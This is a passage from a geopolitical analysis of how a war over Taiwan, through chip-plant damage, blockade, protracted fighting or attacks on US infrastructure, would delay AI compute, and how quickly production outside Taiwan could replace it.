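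China could also slow American AI without destroying the plants. A blockade could stop chip exports, and Beijing could lift it in return for concessions. Bombing the plants would give up that leverage and ruin an industry that China hopes to own. A deliberate attack makes sense mainly if Beijing no longer expects to win Taiwan and wants to deny its chips to the United States for years. Such an attack seems unlikely, though it could become more tempting if a war were going badly for China.

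Chinese fears about American AI are therefore evidence that a conflict might become more likely, but weaker evidence that China would target Taiwan's chip plants if one began.

### How long it would take to replace TSMC

Estimates of the time needed to replace Taiwan's chip production range from under two years to more than a decade. Much of the disagreement is about what has to be replaced.

Estimates of how long rivals would need to catch up with TSMC start at about 20 months. That figure deserves little weight because its basis is unclear, but it makes most sense as the time needed to match TSMC's technology. Samsung and Intel already have advanced plants and could perhaps learn to make chips as good as TSMC's in that time. Making as many chips as TSMC would take longer because they would need more buildings, machines and trained staff.

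Martin and colleagues at RAND estimated in 2022 that the United States and its allies would need two to five years to build and equip enough plants to offset the lost volume of Taiwan's chip production. They call their assumptions about machinery, permits and workers optimistic. AI accelerators were a much smaller business then, so the industry would now have more to replace.

A current project suggests that five years may be too short. Focus Taiwan's *Musk's Terafab plan poses no short-term threat to TSMC* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a veteran chip analyst expected Elon Musk's planned chip complex in Texas to take five to ten years. TSMC, Samsung and Intel could build faster because they have experience and existing sites, while Musk would be starting almost from nothing. Governments in a crisis could also speed up permits and pay for several plants at once. But Musk can buy equipment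 from a supply chain that is still intact.

Some industry specialists expect a setback of a decade or more because they assume Taiwan's engineers would be lost along with its plants. New plants would then open with inexperienced staff and might take years to produce a high share of working chips. If most of the engineers escaped, or if Taiwan stayed free and rebuilt its own plants, an estimate closer to RAND's would be more reasonable.

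The supply of EUV lithography machines would also limit how fast the lost plants could be replaced. By May 2024 ASML had shipped more than 200 of these machines, and TSMC had bought more of them than any other company. If a war destroyed 150 and ASML could build 50 a year, replacing them would take three years even if no other chipmaker received any. ASML would have trouble building more if its own suppliers were short of chips.

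AI might recover before the rest of the chip industry. If AI companies could outbid phone makers, the first new plants might supply them with much of what they bought before the war, though the AI companies would also need new packaging plants.

The table gives rough ranges for the time until AI developers could again buy about as many accelerators as before the war. The ranges are judgments based on these estimates and on how long idle plants take to restart.

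| What happens to the plants | What is lost | If Taiwan stays free | If China controls Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage from the fighting | Anything from a power line to most of the machines | A few months to five years | Two to ten years |
| Demolition | Most of the machines | Two to five years, or longer if engineers are lost | Two to ten years |
| Remote disabling | The use of EUV machines, perhaps with no physical damage | Weeks to months, if ASML can reverse it | Two to ten years |
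| Capture | Access to the plants, which may be intact | Does not apply | Months if Washington permits trade, otherwise two to ten years |

If China controls Taiwan, the condition of the island's chip plants matters little to American AI developers unless Washington allows trade with the plants. But serious damage would delay those developers' chip supply by years if Taiwan stays free.

The formula for the installed stock converts these times into delays. If plants outside Taiwan keep supplying a tenth of the normal number of chips, with no growth, until the replacement plants open, AI compute would be about 20 months behind its normal path after two years and about four and a half years behind after five. In practice, new plants would open in stages, which would shorten the delay, while failing chips would lengthen it.

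## A war that lasts for years

If the first campaign over Taiwan ended without a clear winner, the war could continue for years, with long pauses while both sides rebuilt their forces. AI developers would go without most new chips for much longer than in a short war, and problems that hardly mattered in the first year would become serious.

Analysts disagree on how long a war must last to count as protracted. In the late 1980s, RAND researchers set the minimum at 30 days for a war with the Soviet Union, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point. *Protracted Great-Power War* (Krepinevich 2020) uses 18 months, which is more useful for analyzing AI progress because most of the effects described here take more than a year to appear.

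### Why a war meant to be short might continue

American and Chinese planners both hope for a quick victory. The defense scholars Hal Brands and Michael Beckley, quoted by Fox News, think both sides are preparing for the wrong kind of war.

*Rolling the Iron Dice* (2023), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explains how a short war could turn into a long one. Each side fires most of its long-range missiles in the opening weeks, until neither can mount another large offensive. But neither can stop the other from rearming, so both rebuild and the fighting can resume. Geography makes this more likely, because the United States and China can badly damage each other across the Pacific but cannot decisively defeat each other.

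Leaders might also refuse to accept the first result. Xi Jinping has tied unification to China's "national rejuvenation" by 2049, and a failed invasion could threaten the survival of the regime. *Pathways to Protraction* (Greitens, 2025) argues that Xi would therefore have a strong incentive to keep fighting to try to wear down Taiwan and the United States. China might fall back on a blockade, which a Chinese military text from 2006 describes as a large, long-term operation.

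Heavy losses can make compromise harder for any government. Krepinevich notes that in the First World War both sides wanted a victory large enough to justify the lives already lost. A government may also hold out for a political change on the other side. The Confederacy kept fighting partly because it hoped a peace candidate would win the American election of 1864, and Beijing could similarly wait for a new American president.

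Nuclear weapons discourage either side from trying to end the war with a decisive blow. Krepinevich argues that a war between nuclear powers can last for years only if both limit its violence, and that neither could demand unconditional surrender. The political scientist Joshua Rovner, whom Greitens quotes, argues that efforts to avoid a nuclear catastrophe make a long conventional war more likely. But nuclear weapons could also shorten a war. A government facing defeat might use one, and fear of this could persuade both sides to settle.

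None of these arguments gives a probability. RAND's *Thinking Through Protracted War with China* (2025) presents nine scenarios to test whether such wars are plausible. In one, according to the Taipei Times, China blockades and invades Taiwan, the United States intervenes, and both countries suffer catastrophic losses without being able to win. Krepinevich wrote in 2020 that the chance of a long great-power war might be low, but in a later essay for the Hudson Institute he called a long conventional war with China "perhaps likely". An earlier RAND study found that predictions of how long great-power wars would last have often been wrong, a reason to distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

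### Munitions and shipyards

The United States would start a war over Taiwan with fewer missiles than it had a year ago. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* (2026) estimates how much of its stocks the war with Iran used up, and CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* (2026) estimates when they will return to their prewar levels:

| Missile | Purpose | Share of prewar stock used | Expected recovery |
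|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Air and missile defense | About half | Mid-2029 or later |
| THAAD | Missile defense | About half | End of 2029 |
| SM-3 and SM-6 | Air and missile defense from ships | About a third | Early 2029 |
| Tomahawk | Long-range attack from ships | About a third | Late 2030 |
| JASSM | Long-range attack from aircraft | About a third | Within about a year |
| PrSM | Attack from ground launchers | About half | Within months |

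The recovery dates are probably too early, because they account only for the first 39 days of the war. In August, ABC News' *Pentagon pushes defense companies to boost weapons production* (2026) reported that the continuing war was still depleting American stocks.

Money alone cannot speed up munitions production much. Raytheon wants the capacity to make more than 1,000 Tomahawks a year, but it has recently made fewer than 200 a year because past orders were small. CSIS's *Is the United States Prepared for a War with China?* (2026) estimates that a new Tomahawk or THAAD interceptor takes around three years to produce, and that expanding a factory can take 18 to 24 months. In August the Pentagon gave arms makers 21 days to submit plans for "significantly faster" production, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon gives industry 21 days to submit plans*.

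The United States would still have large stocks of guided bombs that are as accurate as a Tomahawk, but aircraft have to fly close to Chinese defenses to drop them. It hardly used its long-range anti-ship missiles against Iran, but in the CSIS invasion games it ran out of them within a week. *American Defense Planning in the Shadow of Protracted War* (Montgomery and Ouellet, 2024) warns that pursuing a quick victory could leave the United States worse placed for a long war.

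China has a growing advantage in replacing ships. It built 636,208 tons of naval vessels in 2024 and 2025, while the United States built 270,509 tons, according to *China built more than twice naval tonnage of US in 2024-25* (Ruitenberg, 2026). In the previous two years, the United States built slightly more than China. These totals can jump when a yard finishes one very large ship, and the American fleet is still more than twice as heavy as China's.

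The United States would struggle to catch up during a war. Only two of its shipyards can build nuclear-powered warships, and a new aircraft carrier has slipped two years to 2034 because the yard has no room to assemble it (Kazianis 2026, *China Is Launching A New Aircraft Carrier Every 20 Months*). If the United States lost a large warship in the first month, it probably could not replace it before the war ended. China's yards build faster, but they are within range of American missiles.

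Low weapons stocks would not reopen Taiwan to trade, which is what matters for AI. A country that can no longer mount an invasion or a large air campaign can still lay mines and attack an occasional freighter. Iran has kept most traffic out of the Strait of Hormuz for months with much weaker forces than China's.

### The case for an early settlement

Bloomberg Economics estimates that the war would last a few months, partly because munitions are limited. Limited munitions are a better reason to expect a pause in the fighting than to expect a peace agreement, since both governments could use the pause to rearm.

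Economic damage is a stronger reason to settle, because it continues after the missiles run out. Brookings (2026) suggests that the war could cost the world tens of trillions of dollars and kill tens or hundreds of thousands of people on each side. RAND's 2016 study concluded that economic and political pressures would favor the United States in a long, severe war. China would lose much of its seaborne energy supply, and its internal political divisions could deepen. If Chinese leaders agreed with this, they would have good reason to settle before their position got worse.

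A war over Taiwan is most likely to drag on if each government believes that time is on its side, and both could find evidence for that belief. Bloomberg Economics thinks China's industrial base could let it sustain intense fighting longer than the United States, even with heavy losses. The governments could also disagree about how the war was going, since Chinese officials might hesitate to report failures to Xi.

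Chinese military writing somewhat supports the case for a short war. Greitens notes that the main texts discuss protracted war mostly as something to avoid. But news reports in early 2024 suggested that the war in Ukraine had led Beijing to consider its preparations for a long conflict, and Xi has told officials to prepare for "extreme situations".

Continuous heavy fighting for several years therefore looks unlikely. Short campaigns are easier to imagine, with uneasy ceasefires and a partial blockade between them. Fewer people would die, but the effect on AI progress could be almost as bad, because the chip plants' suppliers and insurers would not trust a new ceasefire after an earlier one had failed.

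### AI chips after the first year

Almost all the chips that AI companies already own would still work during the first year, but many would fail over several years without replacements. The example below starts with an installed stock of 1 and assumes that plants outside Taiwan keep delivering a tenth of the prewar number of chips each year, with no growth. In the middle column, 9% of the stock fails every year, the upper estimate from Meta's training run. In the last column, losses rise to 25% a year after the third year, as the chips near the end of their typical life.

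| End of year | Stock with no failures | Stock with 9% failing each year | Stock with 9%, then 25%, failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 3 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 1.80 | 1.29 | 0.95 |

After five years, AI compute would be about 4.4 years behind its normal path if no chips failed, and slightly more than five years behind in the table's worst column. Failures add only about eight months to the delay because most of it comes from the missing new chips. But they determine whether the stock of compute grows slowly or shrinks. A developer with a shrinking stock would have to give up existing work to start anything new.

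A longer war could also cut off some of the chips this example assumes are still available. Greitens warns that North Korea might take advantage of a crisis elsewhere in Asia to attack South Korea. If the fighting reached South Korea's memory plants, the processors made in Arizona would be of little use for new accelerators.

### Slower progress in software

Better algorithms would help less each year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, with the same assumptions as before and no growth in compute, the length of the tasks that AI can complete grows by about 45% in the first year, 22% in the second and 15% in the third. The normal rate is 230% a year. After three years, AI would be almost two and a half years behind where it would have been at the normal rate.

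Experts disagree on whether AI systems doing the research could keep algorithms improving quickly on old chips. This question matters little in an interruption of a few months, but would be the largest uncertainty about AI progress in a three-year war.

### New plans for money and compute

Investors could keep paying for data centers through a short interruption. By the second year, they would have to decide whether to finance buildings that might stand empty for years. Many would probably stop, which would slow the recovery.

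But companies that already owned chips might do well. Rents for working accelerators would rise, so a cloud company could earn more from the chips it had while spending much less on new equipment. Some of that money could go into software that uses chips more efficiently or into chip plants outside Taiwan. Governments would have similar reasons to fund both, although war spending would compete for the same money and probably raise interest rates.

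A long shortage would also make government rationing more likely. During the Second World War, the United States divided its steel, copper and aluminum among government agencies, which passed their shares on to contractors. The Defense Production Act of 1950 still lets the president put defense orders first and allocate scarce materials. The armed forces would claim some compute, but the effect on frontier AI would depend more on how the government divided the rest.

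Dividing compute evenly among banks, hospitals, cloud customers and AI developers would keep many services running but slow progress at the frontier. Concentrating it would have the opposite effect. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used about 3.5 times as much compute as OpenAI alone. If the government had pooled all of it in one project, the increase over OpenAI's compute would have equaled a little more than a year of OpenAI's usual growth. The gain would come only once, and customers would lose most of the services that those chips had been running. The developers' combined research might not speed up, but the best single model could still improve.

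### Gross and Sampat's study of wartime research

People who expect a long war to speed up AI often point to the Second World War, which produced radar, mass-produced penicillin and the atomic bomb. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat measured the longer-term effects of American war research by studying the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that directed much of it. The OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities and spent about $7.4 billion in today's money.

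Gross and Sampat linked these contracts to the full record of American patents. They then compared technologies and counties that received a lot of OSRD money with those that received little, both before and after the war. As a further check, they compared American patents with British and French ones in the same fields.

By 1970, American patenting in the fields the OSRD had supported was more than 50% higher than in Britain and France, according to NBER's *World War II R&D Spending Catalyzed Post-War Innovation Hubs*, a summary of the first version of the study. A doubling of OSRD patents in the 1940s was associated with 60–65% higher employment in communications and electronics manufacturing in the 1970s.

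A 2023 version measures the share of patents that the OSRD funded in each technology cluster (one field of technology in one area). ITIF's *R&D Spending During WWII Spurred a Sustained Wave of Innovation* (2023) reports that each doubling of this share was associated with 30% more patents by 1970 and more than twice as much employment in high-tech manufacturing in 1980.

The timing of these gains matters most for AI. The war produced quick gains on urgent problems, and patenting surged in the heavily funded places and fields. Patenting fell back to its prewar level when the war ended, and its long rise began only later, in peacetime.

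The study cannot show that the war increased innovation overall. It compares places and fields with each other, so some of the gains could reflect scientists moving away from other work. The growth was also concentrated in counties that were already strong in the same technologies before the war. Cold War military spending, which went to many of the same industries, may also explain part of the later rise.

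### Television during the war

War can hold back a civilian technology, as it did with television. The BBC closed its television service on September 1, 1939, and did not resume it until June 1946. In the United States, commercial broadcasts began in July 1941, but the government stopped production of television sets for civilians the following spring. Factories and engineers turned to radar and other military electronics.

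Television technology still improved during the war. RCA, the leading American television company, developed a much more sensitive camera tube, partly with military funding, and broadcasters adopted it afterward. Television then spread quickly, reaching about ten million American homes by 1951. The war probably improved the cameras, but it delayed the industry by several years. As with the OSRD, most of the civilian benefit came after the war.

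### Whether AI resembles these cases

The OSRD more than doubled what the American government had been spending on scientific research. AI does not have the same shortage of money. The world may soon spend $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, a rate that would use up the OSRD's whole budget in less than three days. Even an OSRD scaled up to the size of today's economy would add little to what AI companies already spend. In a long war over Taiwan, the shortage of chips would also limit what additional money could buy.

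The OSRD's methods might not transfer well either. *Innovation in times of Covid-19* (2022) summarizes research on the OSRD and the pandemic. That research found that crises favor applied work, several parallel attempts at the same goal, and looser rules about who profits from the results. Parallel attempts made sense for vaccines, but they would use up scarce compute if several companies trained similar models. Applied work would do more to improve the use of existing models than to advance the frontier. Looser rules could help more, because companies that shared results would not have to repeat each other's experiments.

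*The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) warns against applying the wartime experience too freely to other problems. That experience is most relevant to fields that receive little money now but would become urgent in a war, such as new ways to make advanced chips or to train models on much less hardware. A large public program could speed these up. But new ways of making chips would help frontier AI only after someone had built the plants to use them, which could take longer than the war.

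## Rebuilding chip production outside Taiwan

A conflict that cut off Taiwan's chips would give governments and companies a strong reason to build plants elsewhere. If those plants opened and Taiwan's also resumed production, the world could eventually have more AI chips than it would have had without the conflict. The chip shortage of 2020–23 is a small test of this idea, because it led to new plants on three continents.

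### The shortage of 2020–23

When the pandemic closed car factories in the spring of 2020, carmakers canceled their chip orders. Chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the chip plants were full. A fire at a Japanese plant and a winter storm in Texas made the shortage worse in early 2021. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical buyer's stock of chips had fallen from 40 days' worth in 2019 to less than five in 2021.

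Chipmakers responded to the shortage by expanding. TSMC's capital spending rose from about $17 billion in 2020 to $36 billion in 2022. Then people bought fewer phones and PCs, and the shortage turned into a glut. TSMC's revenue in dollars fell by about 9% in 2023.

AI developers later got some use out of this expansion. *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) describes how TSMC is converting 5-nanometer machines in Tainan to make 3-nanometer chips, mainly because of demand from AI. The company bought many of those machines during the shortage years, when phones were the main use for such chips. This is the best evidence that a shortage can eventually speed up AI, but the benefit came several years later, and TSMC would have bought some of the machines anyway.

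### Subsidies, tariffs and the deal with Taiwan

The shortage also helped persuade Congress to subsidize American plants. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided $39 billion for chip manufacturing and a 25% tax credit, which Congress raised to 35% in 2025. By the end of 2024 the Commerce Department had awarded up to $7.9 billion to Intel, $6.6 billion to TSMC and $4.7 billion to Samsung. In 2025 the government exchanged Intel's unpaid grants for a stake of about 10% in the company.

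TSMC's plans for Arizona grew over the same period. EconoTimes' *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion U.S. Chip Expansion* (2026) lists a $12 billion project in May 2020, more than $65 billion by April 2024 and $165 billion in March 2025. The original project came before both the CHIPS Act and the worst of the shortage, so neither can explain it. The subsidy probably mattered more in 2024, when TSMC (2024) announced a third fab together with its proposed grant.

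Under Donald Trump, tariffs became the main form of pressure. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies building in the United States. In January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips but exempted those for American data centers.

The same month, the United States and Taiwan agreed on a trade deal. Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee up to $250 billion in further credit. In return, the United States would cut its general tariff on Taiwanese goods to 15%. A Taiwanese company building an American chip plant could also import 2.5 times the plant's planned output without paying chip tariffs during construction, and 1.5 times its output afterward. While building a plant designed for 20,000 wafers a month, for example, a company could import the chips from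 50,000 Taiwanese wafers a month free of those tariffs. The terms encourage companies to build in the United States but don't require them to close operations in Taiwan.

In July 2026 TSMC pledged another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing its stated total investment there to $265 billion. At a ceremony on December 4, Trump put the total at $365 billion. TSMC then told Reuters that the official figure was still $265 billion, because its chairman, C.C. Wei, had only repeated the July pledge (凤凰网科技's *台积电否认对美追加1000亿美元投资* (2026)).

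The pledge exceeds four years of TSMC's current worldwide capital spending, but it has no deadline. When analysts asked for a timetable, Wei said the pace would depend on the market and customers, according to the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

### TSMC's plants in Arizona

Chipmakers name each generation of their technology after a length, with smaller lengths for newer generations. Most AI accelerators now use 4- or 3-nanometer processes. TSMC's A16 and A14 processes come after its 2-nanometer process.

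| Plant | Process | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | 4-nanometer | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | 3-nanometer | Built, with machines going in; volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | 2-nanometer and A16 | Under construction; machines due from September 2027 |
| Fab 4 | 2-nanometer and A16 | Early construction |
| Fab 5 | Probably A14 or later | Ground broken on December 4 |
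| Packaging plant 1 | Advanced packaging | Early construction |

TSMC's first Arizona fab now contributes to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), which is also the source for the third fab's dates. Despite early worries that American workers could not match Taiwanese quality, the first fab's share of working chips is comparable to that of TSMC's plants in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*.

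The fab's output is still small. TSMC does not publish the figure, but a blog post, *Intel's Fab 52 Surpasses TSMC Arizona in Size and Output* (2025), puts it at about 20,000 wafers a month in late 2025. The post is a weak source, though its number matches the capacity TSMC announced for the site in 2020. By comparison, TrendForce, a market research firm, expects TSMC's 3-nanometer lines in Taiwan to reach about 180,000 wafers a month by the end of this year.

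Most of the Arizona wafers may not be for AI. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) reports that the site supplies Apple with 100 million chips a year. If a typical chip measures 100 square millimeters, a wafer holds roughly 600, and Apple's order takes about 14,000 wafers a month. In a crisis, TSMC could give that capacity to Nvidia, whose Blackwell chips it already makes on the same lines. The first extra processors would be finished at least three months after the switch.

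### Intel, Samsung and the packaging gap

Intel's Fab 52 in Arizona is the largest advanced chip plant in the United States. It can process about twice as many wafers a month as TSMC's first Arizona fab, according to TrendForce's *Intel Fab 52 Reportedly Rivals TSMC Arizona Phase 1 and 2* (2025). It uses a newer process called 18A, mostly for Intel's own PC processors. Before the plant could take over Nvidia's orders, Nvidia would have to redo much of the physical design for 18A, and Intel would have to get enough working chips from each wafer. At the end of 2025, Intel was having more trouble with this than TSMC.

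Samsung announced a $17 billion plant in Taylor, Texas, in 2021 and planned to open it in 2024. It postponed the opening because it lacked customers until Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract in July 2025 for chips to be made there. The delay shows that a building and a subsidy are not enough to start production if customers doubt the manufacturing process. Taylor will probably add little to the supply of AI chips before 2027.

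Packaging is the weakest part of the American supply chain. TSMC only began early construction of its first packaging plant in Arizona this spring, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to start production at a nearby plant in early 2028. Until one of these plants opens, processors made in Arizona will depend on packaging in Asia.

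Intel already has advanced packaging plants in New Mexico and Malaysia. Its method connects chips through small silicon bridges instead of a full slice of silicon. Wei said in July that TSMC's tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth, and that Intel's method would be a welcome addition. If more AI companies design accelerators for Intel's method in peacetime, they will have an alternative to TSMC's packaging ready in a crisis.

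### How many accelerators the world could finish without Taiwan

The delay formula for the installed stock depends on f, the fraction of new AI chips that would still arrive if Taiwan's exports stopped. Processors are not the main limit on f. A wafer might yield 50 good dies (single chips) of the size used in Blackwell, enough for 25 two-die accelerators. Arizona's 20,000 wafers a month could supply six million accelerators a year, equivalent to about 14 million H100s. By extrapolation from Epoch AI's figures, the world may now be adding 45 million H100-equivalents of AI compute a year. Arizona could make the processors for about 30% of that if Apple and every other customer gave up their share of the wafers.

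Blackwell would also be easier to make without Taiwan than Rubin, its faster successor. Rubin needs a 3-nanometer process, which will not be available in Arizona until 2027. It also needs HBM4 memory, and TSMC makes part of SK Hynix's HBM4 in Taiwan. Blackwell uses older memory that does not depend on TSMC. Nvidia might therefore have to return to Blackwell even though it was about to replace it.

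Without Taiwan's packaging, however, most of those processors would sit in storage. Amkor and Samsung do some comparable packaging in South Korea, and Intel does some in New Mexico and Malaysia. None of them publishes how many accelerators it could finish. Existing customers already use much of these companies' capacity, and each new combination of chip and packaging process needs months of testing. Boards and other parts from Taiwan would also run short.

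The table gives rough estimates of f for interruptions starting on three different dates. The ranges are judgments, and they assume that construction stays on schedule until the interruption starts and that South Korea keeps shipping memory.

| Start of the interruption | Likely f in the first year | Delay to AI compute after one year |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 0.02–0.10 | 10 to 12 months |
| End of 2028 | 0.10–0.20 | 8 to 10 months |
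| End of 2030 | 0.15–0.30 | 7 to 9 months |

The figure of one tenth used in earlier examples is therefore at the optimistic end for a conflict that started now. If the war also closed South Korea's ports, f would stay close to zero in any of these years regardless of Arizona's output, because Micron alone could not supply enough memory.

The estimates rise slowly because Taiwan is expanding too. TSMC plans to build 13 new plants on the island over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Once TSMC completes all the fabs it has announced, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in Arizona. It has not said when that will be, but its older plan, for six fabs, already ran past 2030.

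### What limits the speed of construction

When asked about new competitors, TSMC chief executive C.C. Wei usually says there are "no shortcuts". A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. TSMC had trouble finding workers who could install the machines, so it flew in technicians from Taiwan.

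Later plants have gone faster. In January, Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC had moved production at the second Arizona fab from 2028 to the second half of 2027 because American customers were pressing for an earlier start. In Japan, contractors working around the clock finished a TSMC plant in less than two years, and it began volume production about ten months later. The Japanese plant makes older types of chips, which take fewer steps to make and don't require EUV machines.

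According to Tom's Hardware, once the building is ready, crews need hours or days to install and tune an ordinary machine and much longer for a lithography machine. It then takes months to get the first group of machines working together. EUV machines could also be in short supply. Intel's Fab 52 should eventually hold at least 15 of them, so an annual output of 50 would equip about three plants of that size. ASML is expanding its production for 2028, and TSMC expects no shortage of equipment for its current plans, but a crash program in several countries would need many more machines.

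The loss of Taiwan would not directly stop most deliveries of chipmaking machines. At a ceremony in Arizona for its first machines there, TSMC named six long-standing suppliers, all American, Dutch or Japanese: Applied Materials, ASM, ASML, Lam Research, KLA and Tokyo Electron. But their machines contain chips and parts from Taiwan, so some deliveries would probably be delayed.

People would be harder to replace. SemiAnalysis found that 87% of TSMC's more than 83,000 employees work in Taiwan, where the company also has over 90% of its capacity. About 3,500 people work at the Arizona site. The full campus will need more than 18,000, according to Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus* (2026). In peacetime TSMC can train new staff in Tainan and send experienced engineers to Phoenix, but a war might prevent both.

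TSMC starts each new process in Taiwan because the engineers who run the first production lines have to work closely with those who developed it. It begins using a process abroad only once it works well. Developing a new generation, building the plants and raising output take five to seven years in total. If Taiwan were cut off, TSMC's Arizona plants could keep using the processes they already had but might take much longer to introduce the next one.

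Taiwan's government has an interest in keeping advanced chipmaking on the island. *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (Electronics360, 2025) reported in May 2025 that the government planned tighter controls on exports of advanced process technology and on chip investment abroad. *Taiwan backs TSMC's US expansion while reaffirming advanced chip leadership at home* (Chuang, 2026) describes a softer position in July 2026, when the government said it respected TSMC's expansion in the United States and would also support new fabs in Taiwan.

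### The synthetic rubber program of 1942–44

A wartime government could build faster than a company in peacetime. America's synthetic rubber program in World War II is an encouraging example because it also replaced a supply that came almost entirely from Asia. In early 1942 Japan captured Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, which cut off about 90% of America's natural rubber. The United States used more than 600,000 tons a year and had perhaps a year's supply in stock.

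Before Pearl Harbor, the government had ordered only four small synthetic rubber plants. It now paid for about 50 plants, which private companies built and ran. Companies pooled their patents and agreed on a common recipe. Production started slowly, and officials argued for months over whether to make a key ingredient from oil or from grain alcohol. Output of all types of synthetic rubber then rose very quickly:

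| Year | US synthetic rubber output, approximate |
|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 tons |
| 1942 | 22,000 tons |
| 1943 | 230,000 tons |
| 1944 | More than 750,000 tons |

Synthetic rubber replaced the lost imports within about three years. Until then, the country drew on its stock of rubber, and it rationed tires and lowered the speed limit to make them last.

The comparison with chips fails in several ways. German chemists had developed this type of rubber around 1930, and American companies knew the process. Many companies could supply the equipment, which was familiar from oil refineries, while only ASML makes EUV machines. A written recipe was also enough to start making rubber at a new site, but it is not enough for chips. Chipmakers such as TSMC, Intel and Samsung also use different processes, so they could not simply agree on a common one.

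AI chips improve so quickly that a plant designed today would make outdated products by the time it opened, whereas a ton of rubber was as useful in 1944 as in 1941. AI developers would be better off in one respect, because most of the chips already in data centers would keep working for years, while tires wear out in use.

A crash program for chips could speed up permits, construction and funding, which often delay American projects. It could do less to speed up getting machines and training workers. With enough experienced engineers, a new plant might reach useful output in about three years instead of four or five, but a shortage of them could easily make it take longer than in peacetime. The quickest gains would come from using buildings that already exist, such as the second Arizona fab, and from converting ordinary packaging plants to package accelerators.

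The rubber industry's experience after the war matters as much for AI as the speed of construction. Natural rubber returned to the market, and by 1949 American synthetic output had fallen to about half its wartime peak. The government sold most of the plants to private companies in 1955. Demand had grown by then, and Americans were soon using more synthetic rubber than natural. The war left the world with more rubber, but demand took about a decade to catch up.

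### More chips, or the same chips at a higher price

A supply shock could speed up AI in the long run if Taiwan's plants recovered, the replacements built elsewhere opened anyway, and AI companies still wanted the combined output. If Taiwan's plants were demolished or China conquered the island, new plants elsewhere would mostly replace lost production. Building them might leave less money and equipment for growth than in peacetime.

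The higher cost of American chips is a minor problem for AI. TSMC expects its new foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and three to four later. Its gross margin was 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026. On the $40,000 accelerator in the earlier example, a 30% increase in the suppliers' $10,000 share would add only $3,000.

It matters more whether the new plants add to the world's capacity or replace plants that would have been built elsewhere. TSMC attributes its recent expansion mainly to demand for AI, which it expects to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030. Tariffs and subsidies seem to have influenced where it builds more than how much. Making a chip in Phoenix instead of Tainan makes the world's supply safer but does not increase it. Governments might add capacity by paying for plants that no company would build on its own, and competitors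 could add some too. Wei has said that TSMC is discussing whether it could use Musk's planned Terafab complex, provided that TSMC runs the plant.

The fast growth of AI compute also makes lost time hard to recover. At the present growth rate, raising the world's AI compute 20% above its normal path would put AI only a little over two months ahead, and raising it 50% would gain five months. Making up for a lost year would take 2.6 times the normal amount, which no building program is likely to provide. If growth had slowed to 40% a year by then, 40% more compute would be enough, so new plants could make up much more of the delay.

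Plants outside Taiwan help much more if they are built before an interruption begins. If they can already finish a fifth of the world's accelerators when a one-year interruption starts, AI compute ends the year eight or nine months behind instead of twelve. If companies start building the same plants on the day the interruption begins, the plants open two or more years after it ends and can't reduce the delay until then.

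A short crisis that frightened governments but left Taiwan's plants intact would have the best chance of speeding up AI. In the six-week blockade described earlier, AI companies receive nearly all their chips, only about six weeks late. If the crisis led to new plants that later raised the world's compute by 20%, the gain would slightly exceed the delay. That increase would take at least three or four years, and companies would have to keep building after the crisis passed. After the last chip shortage, many cut back. Samsung postponed its Texas plant, and Intel moved the opening of a large site in Ohio from 2025 to 2030 or later.

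## Attacks on power grids and data centers in the United States

The conflicts described so far stop new chips from reaching American data centers but leave the chips already there running. An attack on the United States could destroy some of those chips or cut off their electricity. Because 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, damage there would hurt frontier AI more than similar damage anywhere else.

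### Chinese hackers in American infrastructure

The US government says the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that the group had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transportation and water organizations, and had kept its access to some of them for at least five years. The choice of victims did not fit ordinary spying, and the agencies concluded with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services in a crisis or war. They did not report any outage caused by the group.

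The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) judges that the intrusions are probably meant to undermine American support for Taiwan in a conflict. It expects China to begin by attacking the American military's communications and logistics networks, and civilian targets of political or economic importance. China's aim would be to deter the United States from intervening and to turn the American public against the war.

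Most of the public evidence about intent is indirect, because it comes from the choice of targets. China denies any connection with Volt Typhoon, but The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made remarks at a closed meeting in Geneva that the Americans present took as an admission of involvement and a warning about Taiwan. Spying and preparing an attack can also look alike. In 2024 a separate Chinese campaign, Salt Typhoon, got into several American telecommunications companies to collect intelligence, and the Department of Defense notes that hackers can later use such access for an attack.

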